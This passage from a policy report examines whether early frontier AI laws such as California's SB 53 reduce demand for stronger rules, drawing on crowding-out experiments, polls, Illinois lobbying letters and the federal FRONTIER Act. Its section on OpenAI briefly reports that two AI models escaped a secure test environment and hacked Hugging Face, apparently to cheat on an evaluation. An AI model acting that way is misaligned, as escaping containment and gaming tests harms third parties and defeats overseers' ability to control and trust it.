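| 402 online | Carbon tax, with its costs spelled out | Green energy default | 45% | 26% |
| 400 online | Carbon tax, with its costs spelled out | Pension default (unrelated) | 44% | 44%* |
| 409 online | Carbon tax | Green energy default | 61% | 43% |
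| 401 online | Social Security expansion | Pension default | 59% | 41% |
| 321 policy school alumni | Carbon tax | Green energy default | 76% | 59% |
| 320 policy school alumni | Social Security expansion | Pension default | 64% | 54%* |
| 379 online | Carbon tax | Green energy default | 70% | 60%* |

Support fell in every comparison where the two policies addressed the same problem. The pension default had no effect on support for a carbon tax, so people weren't simply reluctant to pass two policies at once. Considering the tax first didn't reduce support for the nudge. Across the climate experiments, the average drop in support was 0.30 standard deviations, or about 15 percentage points on a question that splits people evenly.

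The alumni are a better guide to legislatures than the online participants because all had attended Carnegie Mellon's public policy school, and 54% said they had held a job that influenced policy. Even among those with policymaking experience, the drop in support was significant for both the carbon tax and Social Security.

The last experiment tested whether accurate information removes the effect. Support for the tax was 70% among people who considered it first and 60% among people who considered the nudge first. A third group also considered the nudge first, but learned that it would have little effect on total emissions, and 72% of that group backed the tax. Support for the nudge stayed about the same, at 79% compared with 82%. Telling people that the tax revenue could pay for cuts in other taxes worked equally well.

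The recovery in support is encouraging for anyone who supports both a weak AI law and a stronger successor. The equivalent for AI would be to tell people what SB 53 does not require. The thermostat model would still predict some fall in demand among people who judge the first law accurately. No fall remained in the experiment, perhaps because the nudge achieved so little that people who judged it accurately had no reason to want less from the tax. But the original 10-point drop in this experiment was only marginally significant, so the full recovery is less certain than the drop across all six experiments.

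The researchers think people favor a cheap solution because they hope to avoid an expensive one. Participants rated the tax as more painful than the nudge, and even those who knew the tax worked better became less willing to pass it when the nudge was available. Voters have less reason for such wishful thinking about AI audits, since a handful of companies would pay for them directly. But it isn't clear how much this difference matters, because in one experiment, spelling out the costs of the tax lowered support for it overall but didn't increase the drop in support caused by the nudge.

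### Companies that act first

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested the buying-off strategy, in which an industry makes modest improvements to weaken demand for a law. They ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials, and the conservation group Audubon helped with the study of activists. Learning that companies had adopted relatively modest voluntary environmental programs made all three groups less inclined to seek strict government rules.

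The results for activists and officials matter most here. An advocacy group that stops asking for AI audits may have a large effect on whether a committee hears an audit bill, while a voter who loses interest has little. Malhotra and colleagues also found the strongest effects when every company in an industry joined the program. SB 53 resembles those programs in that it covers all the largest developers.

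The comparison could mislead in either direction. A company that volunteers to clean up shows some goodwill, and people may decide that it deserves a chance to continue without supervision. A company that complies with a law it fought has shown no such goodwill. But a statute has penalties that an attorney general can enforce, so it may reassure people more than a promise does. An experiment could separate these influences by describing the same safety framework to some people as a voluntary commitment and to others as a legal duty.

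### Reminders of what people have already done

A larger group of studies looks at personal behavior. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, many Japanese households cut their electricity use as part of a campaign called *setsuden*. About four years later, Seth Werfel surveyed 12,000 people, according to Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*. Half read about the campaign and ticked off the energy-saving steps they had taken. The rest either read the description without a checklist or read nothing about it. People who completed the checklist were about 13 percent less likely to support a higher tax on carbon emissions.

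Werfel's paper, *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017), covers more than 14,000 participants and reports larger effects among people who had taken more of the steps. Both groups had lived through the same campaign, so the checklist changed only whether people had their own efforts in mind when they answered the question about the tax. An old measure may therefore reduce support mainly when people are reminded of it.

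*Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022) found a similar effect among 1,846 owners of small rural properties in New Zealand, some of whom first read about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste at home. The research institute Landcare Research reports that reading this lowered support for national climate policy and was less likely to lower support for biodiversity policy. As in the carbon tax experiments, the effect was stronger when the small step and the large one addressed the same problem.

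The wider literature is much less worrying. *Meta-analysis of pro-environmental behaviour spillover* (Maki, Carrico and colleagues, 2019) pooled 77 effects from 22 studies in which an intervention changed one environmental behavior and researchers then measured another outcome. The average effect on support for policy was −0.01 standard deviations, a drop of about half a percentage point on an evenly split question, compared with 15 points in the carbon tax experiments. People's intentions to do something else for the environment rose slightly, by 0.17 standard deviations.

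These results conflict less than they seem to. A green energy default and a carbon tax are both government policies for cutting the same emissions, whereas saving energy at home is not an alternative policy. A weak AI law and a strong one are also government policies for the same problem, so the carbon tax experiments are the closer comparison, although there are only six of them and one team ran them all. The meta-analysis is a good reason to doubt that doing a little generally makes people want to do less.

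Geiger, Brick and colleagues (2021), in *More green than gray?*, updated the meta-analysis with 38 studies and 26,613 participants. They found strong evidence of no spillover on behavior, but only weak evidence of none on intentions. They didn't examine support for policy, but they note that several studies have questioned the replicability of moral licensing, the idea that a good deed makes people feel entitled to a lapse. The settled-issue effect doesn't depend on moral licensing, since a voter can think that the state has dealt with AI safety without feeling personally virtuous.

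*Moderating spillover* also provides direct evidence against the Japanese result. It reports that thinking about one's own sustainable behavior rarely reduces support for climate policy and can increase it. One condition for reduced support was that the policy's costs appeared to fall on individuals rather than industry. If this applies to AI, support for audits should be fairly safe, because the companies would bear the cost.

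How supporters describe a first step may also matter. *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* (Raimi, 2021) recommends presenting small actions as steps toward a larger goal. Senator Gounardes's talk of a new floor fits this advice better than the claim by the California Governor's Office that SB 53 fills a gap.

### From carbon taxes to AI laws

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the most relevant AI study, a conjoint experiment in seven countries in which people chose between invented policies whose features varied at random. Respondents preferred public rules to self-regulation by companies. In the accompanying survey, people who saw AI as a high risk, or who knew more about it, were more supportive of regulation. Neither result shows whether support for further regulation falls once a law exists.

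In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll by the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, 57% of voters would ban a local data center if the alternative was one with no AI-specific rules, compared with 38% if the alternative was one with mandatory safeguards. Although this looks more like crowding out, the 19-point difference mostly shows that many voters preferred regulation to prohibition. A ban and a regulated data center are mutually exclusive, whereas a state can have both SB 53 and an audit law. The safeguards also included protections against extreme risks, which go well beyond disclosure.

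In the same poll, the AI Policy Institute found that voters preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models over voluntary review, 65% to 22%. Voters who knew that neither SB 53 nor RAISE requires such a review would presumably still consider the laws incomplete.

Researchers could test this directly and cheaply by asking three groups whether they support mandatory audits of AI companies. Before answering, the first group would hear nothing about SB 53, the second would hear about the law, and the third would also hear what it leaves out. Reliably detecting a drop of 5 percentage points would take about 1,600 people in each group. The results would show whether knowing about the law changes support for audits, and whether any change comes from people thinking the law does more than it does.

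Even a clear result would be weak evidence about legislation, because the experiments measure only survey answers. In most of them, people gave their opinion a few minutes after reading about the small measure. The effect could fade within a day, or it could grow as people repeatedly hear that the problem is under control. The carbon tax experiments also showed every participant both policies, whereas few voters ever see a description of SB 53. Suppose learning about the law lowers support for audits by 15 points and one voter in ten has learned about it. Average support then falls by 1.5 points, which an ordinary poll would miss.

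Legislators do hear about existing laws, and some of them voted for SB 53. They are also likely to know more about its gaps, which should weaken the effect if the result of the last carbon tax experiment applies here. Officials in the study by Malhotra and colleagues still became somewhat less supportive of strict rules, but they were answering a survey. A legislator deciding on a real bill has weeks to think and hears from a sponsor arguing for it and lobbyists arguing against it. The Japanese result suggests that one effective tactic for those lobbyists is to keep mentioning the state's existing law.

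### Polls before and after the first laws

Polls can at least show whether demand for AI regulation collapsed after September 2025, but only if the same pollster asked the same question before and after, because results depend heavily on wording. In June 2026, The Center Square found that 45% of registered voters thought there was too little government regulation of AI. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg center surveyed adults that June and July and found that 68% thought so. Part of the gap comes from people with no opinion, who made up about a fifth of the first poll and 1% of the second, but excluding them still leaves a large gap, 56% against 69%. Treating these two polls as a before-and-after comparison would therefore show a large rise or fall in demand, depending on which came first.

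The best before-and-after comparison comes from Quinnipiac University (2026). In April 2025, 69% of American adults said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. In March 2026, after California and New York had passed their laws, 74% said so. The share who thought the government was doing enough fell from 15% to 13%.

Quinnipiac University also asked whether businesses were doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI. This question is closer to the subject of the two laws, though "use of AI" covers far more than the risks of frontier models. The share answering no was 73% before and 76% after. These results show no sign that people felt the transparency problem had been solved.

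The rise in demand for regulation is modest. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed about 1,300 adults in each of two waves, and a change between waves had to be nearly 5 points to be statistically significant. If Quinnipiac's samples were about that size, its 5-point rise would barely be significant. The safer conclusion is that demand held steady or grew.

Annenberg's first wave ran in February and March 2026 and its second in June and July, so it has no data from before SB 53. Between the waves, the share saying the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, which is within the margin of error. Most respondents took part in both waves, and their answers moved in the same direction by 3.4 points (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 7.1). A large fall in demand for regulation would have shown up in the survey, since it picked up a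 rise in opposition to new local data centers from 49% to 61% over the same months.

Other polls instead measure confidence in the government. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. That share rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats but fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. The presidency changed parties between the two surveys, which is a much more likely explanation for these shifts than anything the California or New York state governments did. Fox News found that 63% of voters lacked faith in federal regulation of AI, a share that had barely changed since 2023.

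Steady or rising demand doesn't rule out a settled-issue effect, because people were also becoming more worried. In the Quinnipiac polls, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. Gallup (2026) found that the share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good rose 11 points, to 47%. In the thermostat model, the public may have wanted more regulation than before while giving the government some credit for the new laws. Without those laws, demand might have risen by 7 points instead of 5. All these polls predate the surge of public concern in autumn 2026.

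National polls are poorly suited to detecting the effect of two state laws. Most respondents live in other states, and many probably take "the government" to mean the federal government. When Annenberg asked who should lead on regulating AI, 52% chose the federal government and 15% chose the states. Someone who wants the federal government to lead could know about SB 53 and still answer that the government has done too little.

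Neither California nor New York, the obvious places to look, has a usable series of polls. Carnegie California (2025) ran a broad survey on AI in the year that Newsom signed SB 53, but in 2023 and 2024 it had asked about AI in the context of global affairs. In June 2025, six months before Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, Shelter's *NEW POLL* (2025) reported that 84% of people in a survey by his firm supported the bill and 8% opposed it. The following April, Siena Research Institute's *NY Split on Pros and Cons of AI* (2026) found that 43% of New Yorkers thought AI's disadvantages were too great, while 37% disagreed. These two New York polls can't show a trend because one asked about a bill and the other about the technology.

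The 84% figure suggests how New Yorkers could come to overrate their law. Shelter described RAISE as requiring companies to test for catastrophic risks before releasing their products. Someone who remembers the June description and later hears that the governor signed the RAISE Act could easily miss the amendment and think New York has the stronger version.

New polls could still help, but only if they are large. If a pollster had interviewed 1,000 people in California and 1,000 in the rest of the country before SB 53, and did the same again now, the difference between the two trends would have a margin of error of about 6 points. A pollster could detect a collapse in Californians' demand for regulation that way, but not a drop of 2 or 3 points.

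## The "already regulated" argument in letters, testimony and draft federal law

In the spring of 2026, the trade groups that opposed Illinois Senate Bill 315 emphasized how it differed from earlier AI laws, even though lobbyists fighting a second law have an obvious reason to keep reminding lawmakers of the first. The bill, which became law that July, copied much of the California and New York text and added an annual third-party audit. Bos (2026), writing for the technology trade association NetChoice in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act VETO REQUEST*, asked Governor JB Pritzker to reject the bill. Supporters had described it as aligned with the California and New York laws, but Bos called that misleading because the bill "goes materially further."

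Supporters cited the earlier laws to make the Illinois bill look ordinary, and an opponent replied that it was something new. The "already regulated" argument would have been that the bill added nothing. But Illinois had no frontier AI law for the bill to duplicate. The argument would be easier to make in California, where opponents can compare any new bill with SB 53, so its absence from the Illinois letters doesn't show that it is rare elsewhere.

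### Five ways to use an existing law against a new one

Opponents can use an existing law against a new bill in at least five ways, and each asks something different of the legislature:

- **Duplication:** companies already have this duty, so the legislature should drop it.
- **Conflict:** a company can't obey both laws, or can do so only at great expense, so the legislature should rewrite the new one.
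- **Prematurity:** the legislature should wait until the first law has had time to work, or until something else is ready.
- **Equivalence:** the state should accept compliance with another government's rules as compliance with its own.
- **Finality:** the existing rules should be the last, whatever they leave out.

A letter that OpenAI sent to Governor Newsom on 11 August 2025 comes closest to a plain duplication argument. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) recommended policies that "avoid duplication and inconsistencies." Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the European Union's Code of Practice, a set of commitments that AI companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California."

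Lehane sent the letter seven weeks before Newsom signed SB 53. A company could therefore make the "already regulated" argument before any American state had a frontier AI law. SB 53 gave opponents of a 2026 bill a closer example than the European code, but they could still have cited the code if SB 53 had failed.

Lehane cited the overlap in asking California to "consider frontier model developers compliant with its state requirements" if they signed a parallel framework, such as the European code, or had an agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had such an agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models.

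Under this proposal, a company would have counted as compliant just by signing the federal agreement. California would have had no say over its terms and no way to penalize a company that broke it. OpenAI's agreement with CAISI covered evaluations of capabilities that affect national security. Those evaluations would not replace incident reports to California or protection for whistleblowers. Lehane made a stronger argument when he wrote that states can't do tests that depend on sensitive information and national security expertise. That is a good reason for federal agencies to test models, but not to excuse a company from publishing a safety framework.

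SB 53's final text includes a much narrower equivalence provision. The Office of Emergency Services can let companies report incidents under a federal rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is about as strict or stricter.

Claims that state rules conflict are common but include few examples. In a post accompanying the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned that "a patchwork of state rules" could slow innovation without improving safety. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that contradictory state requirements could force companies to create separate product lines for different states. King doesn't name two state requirements that a company could not meet at once.

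Two requirements that a company could not both meet would be hard to find among the three frontier laws. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the laws share "the same core regulatory template." New York and Illinois require incident reports within 72 hours and California within 15 days, but a company that reports to all three states within 72 hours meets every deadline. The laws would conflict if, for example, one state required companies to publish security details that another required them to keep secret.

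The Illinois opposition letters don't argue that an existing law should be final, but the Illinois law applies that idea in a small way to local governments. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the law reserves the regulation of AI to the state and preempts local rules. Illinois legislators passed their own law even though California already had one, but they prevented cities such as Chicago from adding to it.

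### The case against the Illinois audit

The Illinois opponents mostly argued that the state was acting too soon. In *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association called the audit requirements "premature." It wanted Illinois to find out first whether qualified auditors existed, what standards they would apply, how the state would keep their work consistent, and whether they needed licenses.

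Other trade groups made a similar complaint. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, told a committee on 20 May that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The head of the Chamber of Progress, whose partners include Google, Apple and Amazon, called the bill "all liability and no standards" (WIRED, *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*).

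These groups may not have reached their objections independently. NetChoice and CCIA both wrote, in almost identical words, that no "credible or standardized ecosystem" existed to carry out the audits.

The opponents wanted Illinois to wait for an auditing profession to develop, which they could have demanded even if California had never passed SB 53. None of the letters asked Illinois to wait and see how SB 53 worked. CCIA recommended the approach of Virginia and Connecticut, which it described as assessing whether independent verification was viable before requiring it. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that earlier versions of Virginia's bill would have created a licensing system for independent verifiers, while the enacted version only ordered a study of one. Virginia had no frontier AI law at the time, so a call for more study can evidently shrink a bill without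 an earlier statute.

The complaint about missing standards has some force. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act OPPOSITION TESTIMONY*, Bos (2026) objected in May to a ban on deploying models that posed an "unreasonable catastrophic risk," and asked whether a 0.1% or 0.01% chance would count as reasonable. A company's lawyers would certainly ask the same question. Bos's veto request, sent a week later, concentrates on the audit and doesn't mention the ban.

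The audit that Illinois adopted requires less agreement about what is safe, because the auditor only checks whether a company complies with the law and follows its own framework. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, makes this point in reply to the trade groups and adds that the audits don't start until 2028. The center expects the requirement to encourage people to develop auditing methods. This seems plausible, since few firms would start auditing AI companies before anyone had to hire them.

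But the center also says that some companies' frameworks contain promises nobody can meaningfully audit, such as "we may also solicit external expert input." An auditor could confirm that a company had kept such a promise and learn almost nothing about its safety.

One remedy would be to make companies write more specific frameworks, and the center urges other states to set standards for what an adequate framework contains. Complaints about missing standards can therefore lead to a stricter law, because a legislator who accepts them can add the standards to the bill. A legislator who accepts that an audit duplicates SB 53 has no reason to improve the bill.

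Illinois legislators amended the audit requirement in response to criticism. Capitol Wolf's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* quotes a lawmaker who saw nothing in the bill to stop "my next-door neighbor" from being an auditor. Amendments then clarified who could do the audits, what they should cover and how auditors would protect confidential information, and postponed the deadline from 2027 to 2028. Senate Republicans, a state agency, the advocacy group Secure AI and Anthropic all contributed to the changes, so the trade groups weren't the only influence. The bill's supporters kept the audit requirement, though the argument that it was premature may have contributed to the one-year delay.

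In the June veto request, Bos suggested that Pritzker could strike out only the audit section, which no other state required, instead of vetoing the whole bill. The rest of the bill would have been close to the California and New York laws. If duplication were the real grievance, NetChoice should have objected most to the rest, since its members would have to file similar documents in a third state.

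This suggests a different way for a first law to hold back a stronger one. Companies already have the staff and procedures to comply with the California template, so another state's copy of it adds little work for them and meets little resistance. Opponents can then concentrate on whatever a new bill adds to the template. Legislators may also come to see the template as normal and expect anyone who wants more to justify the difference. In Illinois the extra provision survived, but two large developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, supported it.

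### OpenAI changes its position

OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill is compatible with its letter to Newsom if its main concern is that rules be consistent, whether strict or lenient. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told an Illinois Senate committee in April 2026 that the federal government was best placed to lead on frontier safety, but that Illinois, California and New York could lead in "advancing aligned frameworks," according to Dougherty.

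By August 2026 OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, wanted stricter rules in California too. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company asked the state to extend SB 53 beyond reporting by requiring companies to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development.

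The month before, two of OpenAI's models had escaped a secure testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find information that would help them cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI had good reason to want to look responsible afterwards, and it may also have learned something about the risk. It may have had a commercial motive too. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new duties could be a "moat" if the state eventually applied them more widely, because they would raise costs for smaller competitors. He also thought the protections might be necessary.

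Whatever its motive, OpenAI asked for new duties to be added to SB 53, as the foothold view would predict. It did not treat the existing law as a reason to oppose further legislation. One company's request after an embarrassing incident is weaker evidence than a bill that passes, but it shows that the best-known source of the equivalence argument dropped its opposition to additional state duties within a year.

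The Illinois audit could also make OpenAI more willing to accept one in California. Opponents usually cite duplication as a reason to reject a bill, but a company that must keep paying for an annual audit in one state loses very little if a second state requires the same report.

### A test of duplication

Almost any bill on frontier AI can look redundant if it is compared with existing law only by subject. A better test of whether a new duty repeats an old one is whether both apply to the same company, cover the same conduct, set the same standard, have the same kind of person check compliance, and lead to the same consequences.

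The table compares two parts of the Illinois law with SB 53. The details of the audit report come from Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

| Question | Annual third-party audit | Incident report within 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Same company? | Yes. Both states single out developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. | Yes. A developer covered in California is generally covered in Illinois. |
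| Same conduct? | Partly. SB 53 makes companies follow their frameworks, but not open their records to an auditor. | Largely. Both states want to hear about serious safety incidents. |
| Same standard? | Largely. The auditor applies the law and the company's own framework. | Nearly. The deadline is 72 hours instead of 15 days. |
| Same verifier? | No. An independent auditor examines the company every year. | Nearly. An office in a different state receives the same facts. |
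| Same remedy? | No. The company must publish a summary and a redacted report, even if it has broken no rule. | Nearly. Both states can fine a company, but Illinois can fine repeat offenders more. |

The Illinois audit adds a check that California's SB 53 lacks, so it doesn't duplicate that law. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that California has to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions to learn that a company has broken its commitments. But the Illinois audit doesn't raise the level of safety a company must reach. An audit of whether the company's framework was adequate would raise that level, and so would also differ from SB 53 in the standard it sets.

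The Illinois incident report largely duplicates those required by California and New York. It can give officials up to 12 days' more warning than California's, which matters only if somebody can use the time. It adds even less for the most urgent incidents, since California and Illinois both require notice within 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law also has a 72-hour deadline, so the Illinois duty adds little to it except another recipient.

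This test shows only whether a duty would make the company do something it doesn't already do. Legislators still have to decide whether the duty is worth its cost. A second office might notice a danger the first overlooked, and a completely new audit might be a waste of money.

### The cost of complying with several laws

The trade groups have a reasonable case on cost, even if the laws don't duplicate one another exactly. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes the state laws as an "emerging patchwork." Each company has to track the definitions, deadlines and filing rules in each one. Illinois, like New York, also requires companies to keep ownership and business details on file. In the first three days of a serious incident, engineers trying to contain the problem may also have to help lawyers describe it to several governments.

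Bos argued that every dollar spent on compliance leaves one less for AI capabilities or safety research. For companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, a shortage of experts is probably a bigger problem than money. Few people understand the safety of frontier models well. Companies would need some of them to answer auditors' questions, and the auditing firms would presumably try to hire them too.

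Repeated audits would be especially wasteful. Suppose an audit costs $4 million and finds 60 of 100 serious lapses. A second state then orders a $4 million audit that applies the same methods to the same documents and finds only 4 more. The second audit costs $1 million per lapse found, 15 times as much as the first. These figures are invented, but a second audit will usually find less than the first unless it examines something different.

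States could avoid most of this waste by accepting the same audit report and a common incident form. That would be a sensible use of equivalence, because the company would still have to do the work and each state could enforce its own law. Lehane's proposal would have let a company sign a document instead of doing the work.

Cost is a weaker objection when a bill requires new safeguards. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI said tighter security during training and evaluation had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." The company was describing the cost of added security, not of duplicate paperwork. Legislators might decide that a safeguard costs too much, but they can't reject it as a duplicate if no existing law requires it.

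Bos also warned that compliance would burden startups most. The Illinois audit requirement applies only to large developers, so startups are exempt. The warning would be stronger if a later legislature lowered the revenue threshold, or if investors expected that to happen.

### A federal law in place of the state laws

Congress could end duplication among the states by passing one national law and barring states from making their own. The "already regulated" argument is most powerful in this form, because the ban would bind state legislators whether or not they found the argument convincing.

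In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The moratorium would have removed state rules without replacing them, so its supporters couldn't claim that AI was already regulated. The vote came about three months before Newsom signed SB 53, so the campaign for preemption did not begin as a reaction to that law. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress set national AI rules and override many of the states' own.

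Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed more of an exchange in June. Their discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have put most of the state template into federal law. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Obernolte's office says roughly the same companies that SB 53 covers would have to publish safety frameworks, report on new models, and report incidents within 15 days.

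The draft also went beyond every state law by requiring large developers to hire federally licensed auditors, called independent verification organizations, to judge whether their frameworks reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. In return, states would have lost the power to regulate AI model development for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that this restriction could preempt the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

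King reports that more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a bipartisan letter against the preemption clause. The letter is evidence against widespread legislative fatigue, but signing a letter takes much less effort than passing a bill, and legislators may defend their right to regulate without planning to use it.

Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would require all frontier developers to report on new models and serious incidents. Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish safety frameworks and hire an auditor to check that they followed them. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would need a licensed organization to judge every six months whether their safety practices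 were adequate.

Americans for Responsible Innovation argued against making SB 53 a national standard, and its objections offer a way to judge the two proposals. The group found that SB 53 lacked verification, standards, a way to update the law and a power to respond to emergencies. It also noted that SB 53 does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it discovers in a model already in use.

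| What SB 53 lacks | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Licensed auditors check every large developer. | Licensed organizations check the very largest developers, and other auditors check the next tier. |
| Standards | Auditors judge whether frameworks are adequate. | The Commerce Department sets minimum requirements for frameworks. Licensed organizations judge adequacy at the very largest developers. |
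| Updating | The department can write rules, and CAISI recommends new definitions each year. | The department reviews its framework requirements every year. |
| Emergency response | No equivalent power. | The department can suspend work on a model, or its use, if it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. |

The FRONTIER Act therefore answers most of the group's objections. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI had called the earlier draft "net-negative as written," but King quotes him describing the new bill as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced." The bill is hard to present as a weak federal law that would merely make people feel safe.

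However, its safety standard is looser than it sounds. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines acceptable mitigation as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model would easily meet the standard, even though many people would still want the company to reduce the 1% risk.

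### What the states could still do

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, third-party audits and incident reports. The section would put the finality argument into law, and unlike the preemption clause in the June draft, it has no expiry date.

The bill doesn't define "new." King takes it to mean state rules that come after the federal law. On that reading, California could keep SB 53 and Illinois could keep its audit, but California could not add one. The lack of an audit there would look like legislative fatigue even if legislators still wanted to strengthen SB 53. A company might argue instead that "new" means anything beyond the federal requirements. The bill bans enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, which gives that reading some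 support. New York's 72-hour deadline could then be at risk too, and courts would have to decide.

*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes the preemption as matched to "the governance functions the Act occupies." Those functions are subjects of regulation, and state and federal rules on the same subject don't always cover the same companies. For example, a frontier developer with $600 million in yearly revenue that has spent $900 million on AI over three years is a large developer under California law but falls below the spending threshold for a federal audit. If California later tried to require an audit, section 9 would block it, even though the state requirement wouldn't duplicate a federal one for that company.

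King identifies a similar gap at the top of the scale. A research company could spend well over $10 billion on AI before earning much revenue, and so avoid the strictest federal assessment. King wants Congress to apply that assessment to any company that crosses either the spending or the revenue threshold. If Congress doesn't, section 9 would keep states from closing the gap with new audit laws.

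States might keep more power over stronger measures than over modest ones. The three areas in section 9 include audits and any approval that a developer must obtain before releasing a model. They don't clearly include a direct safety standard or a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. If the wording means what it appears to mean, Congress would block the next small step after SB 53 but leave room for a larger one. States could not count on this, because a court could still find that the larger measure interfered with the federal system.

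Another gap could open before federal audits begin. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing auditors, and would then need qualified organizations to apply. Section 9 doesn't delay preemption until auditors are licensed. If the trade groups in Illinois were right that credible auditors don't yet exist, states could lose the power to require new audits well before the federal ones began. A simple amendment could fix this by delaying preemption until the department had licensed enough auditors.

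The bill would also make the Commerce Department's emergency power the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the procedure proved too slow or too narrow, Congress would have to change the law, and Americans for Responsible Innovation doubts that it could do so quickly.

In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), one of the bill's sponsors, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, calls it "only the first step," while another, Representative Scott Peters, welcomes uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork." Under section 9 of the bill, Congress would have to take most of the later steps on disclosure, audits and incident reports.

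Congress has moved slowly. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day of its introduction, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of early September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on 17 September that none of the AI bills House committees had approved over the summer had reached the floor. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

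## What happened to frontier AI bills in other states in 2026

Congress left the states free to pass frontier AI laws in 2026, and legislators in at least nine states that had none considered bills. Illinois enacted a stricter law than California's, and Connecticut enacted a small part of the California model. The Massachusetts Senate approved a proposal stricter than the Illinois law, but negotiators were still working on it in early December. Bills in the other six states did not become law.

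The experience of these nine states is relevant to one version of the fatigue claim, that a law in California or New York makes legislators elsewhere feel less need to act. It can't show whether a legislature tires of a subject after legislating on it, because none of the nine had its own frontier AI law at the start of 2026.

### The bills and their outcomes

Most of the bills were based on the California text. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) lists Illinois, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah as states following the lead of California and New York. The *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (International Association of Privacy Professionals, 2026) adds Connecticut, Vermont and Virginia.

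That list stops on 3 March. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reported that by 1 July, Illinois was the only state about to enact a frontier safety law. In October, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still listed only California, New York and Illinois as having such a law.

| State and bill | What it added to SB 53 | Outcome by early December 2026 | Recorded reason |
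|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly third-party audit of compliance; incident reports within 72 hours | Signed on 6 July | Support from both parties, OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Massachusetts Senate economic development bill | Yearly compliance review; outside reviews of catastrophic risk at least every 120 days | In negotiation since 30 July | The House version has no frontier provisions |
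| Michigan HB 4668 | Third-party audit; coverage based on computing costs instead of revenue | Not enacted | Unclear; the bill was far from approval in June |
| Utah HB 286 | Child protection plan | Died when the session ended on 6 March | White House opposition |
| Nebraska LB 1083 | Child protection plan | Not enacted | Unclear |
| Tennessee HB 1898 | Child protection plan | Not enacted | Unclear |
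| Vermont H. 341 | Rules on automated decisions and generative AI | Not enacted | Unclear |
| Virginia HB 713 and SB 365 | Apparently nothing; one kind of duty, compared with three in SB 53 | Not enacted | Unclear |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Nothing; keeps only whistleblower protection | Signed on 27 May | Unclear why legislators left out the rest |

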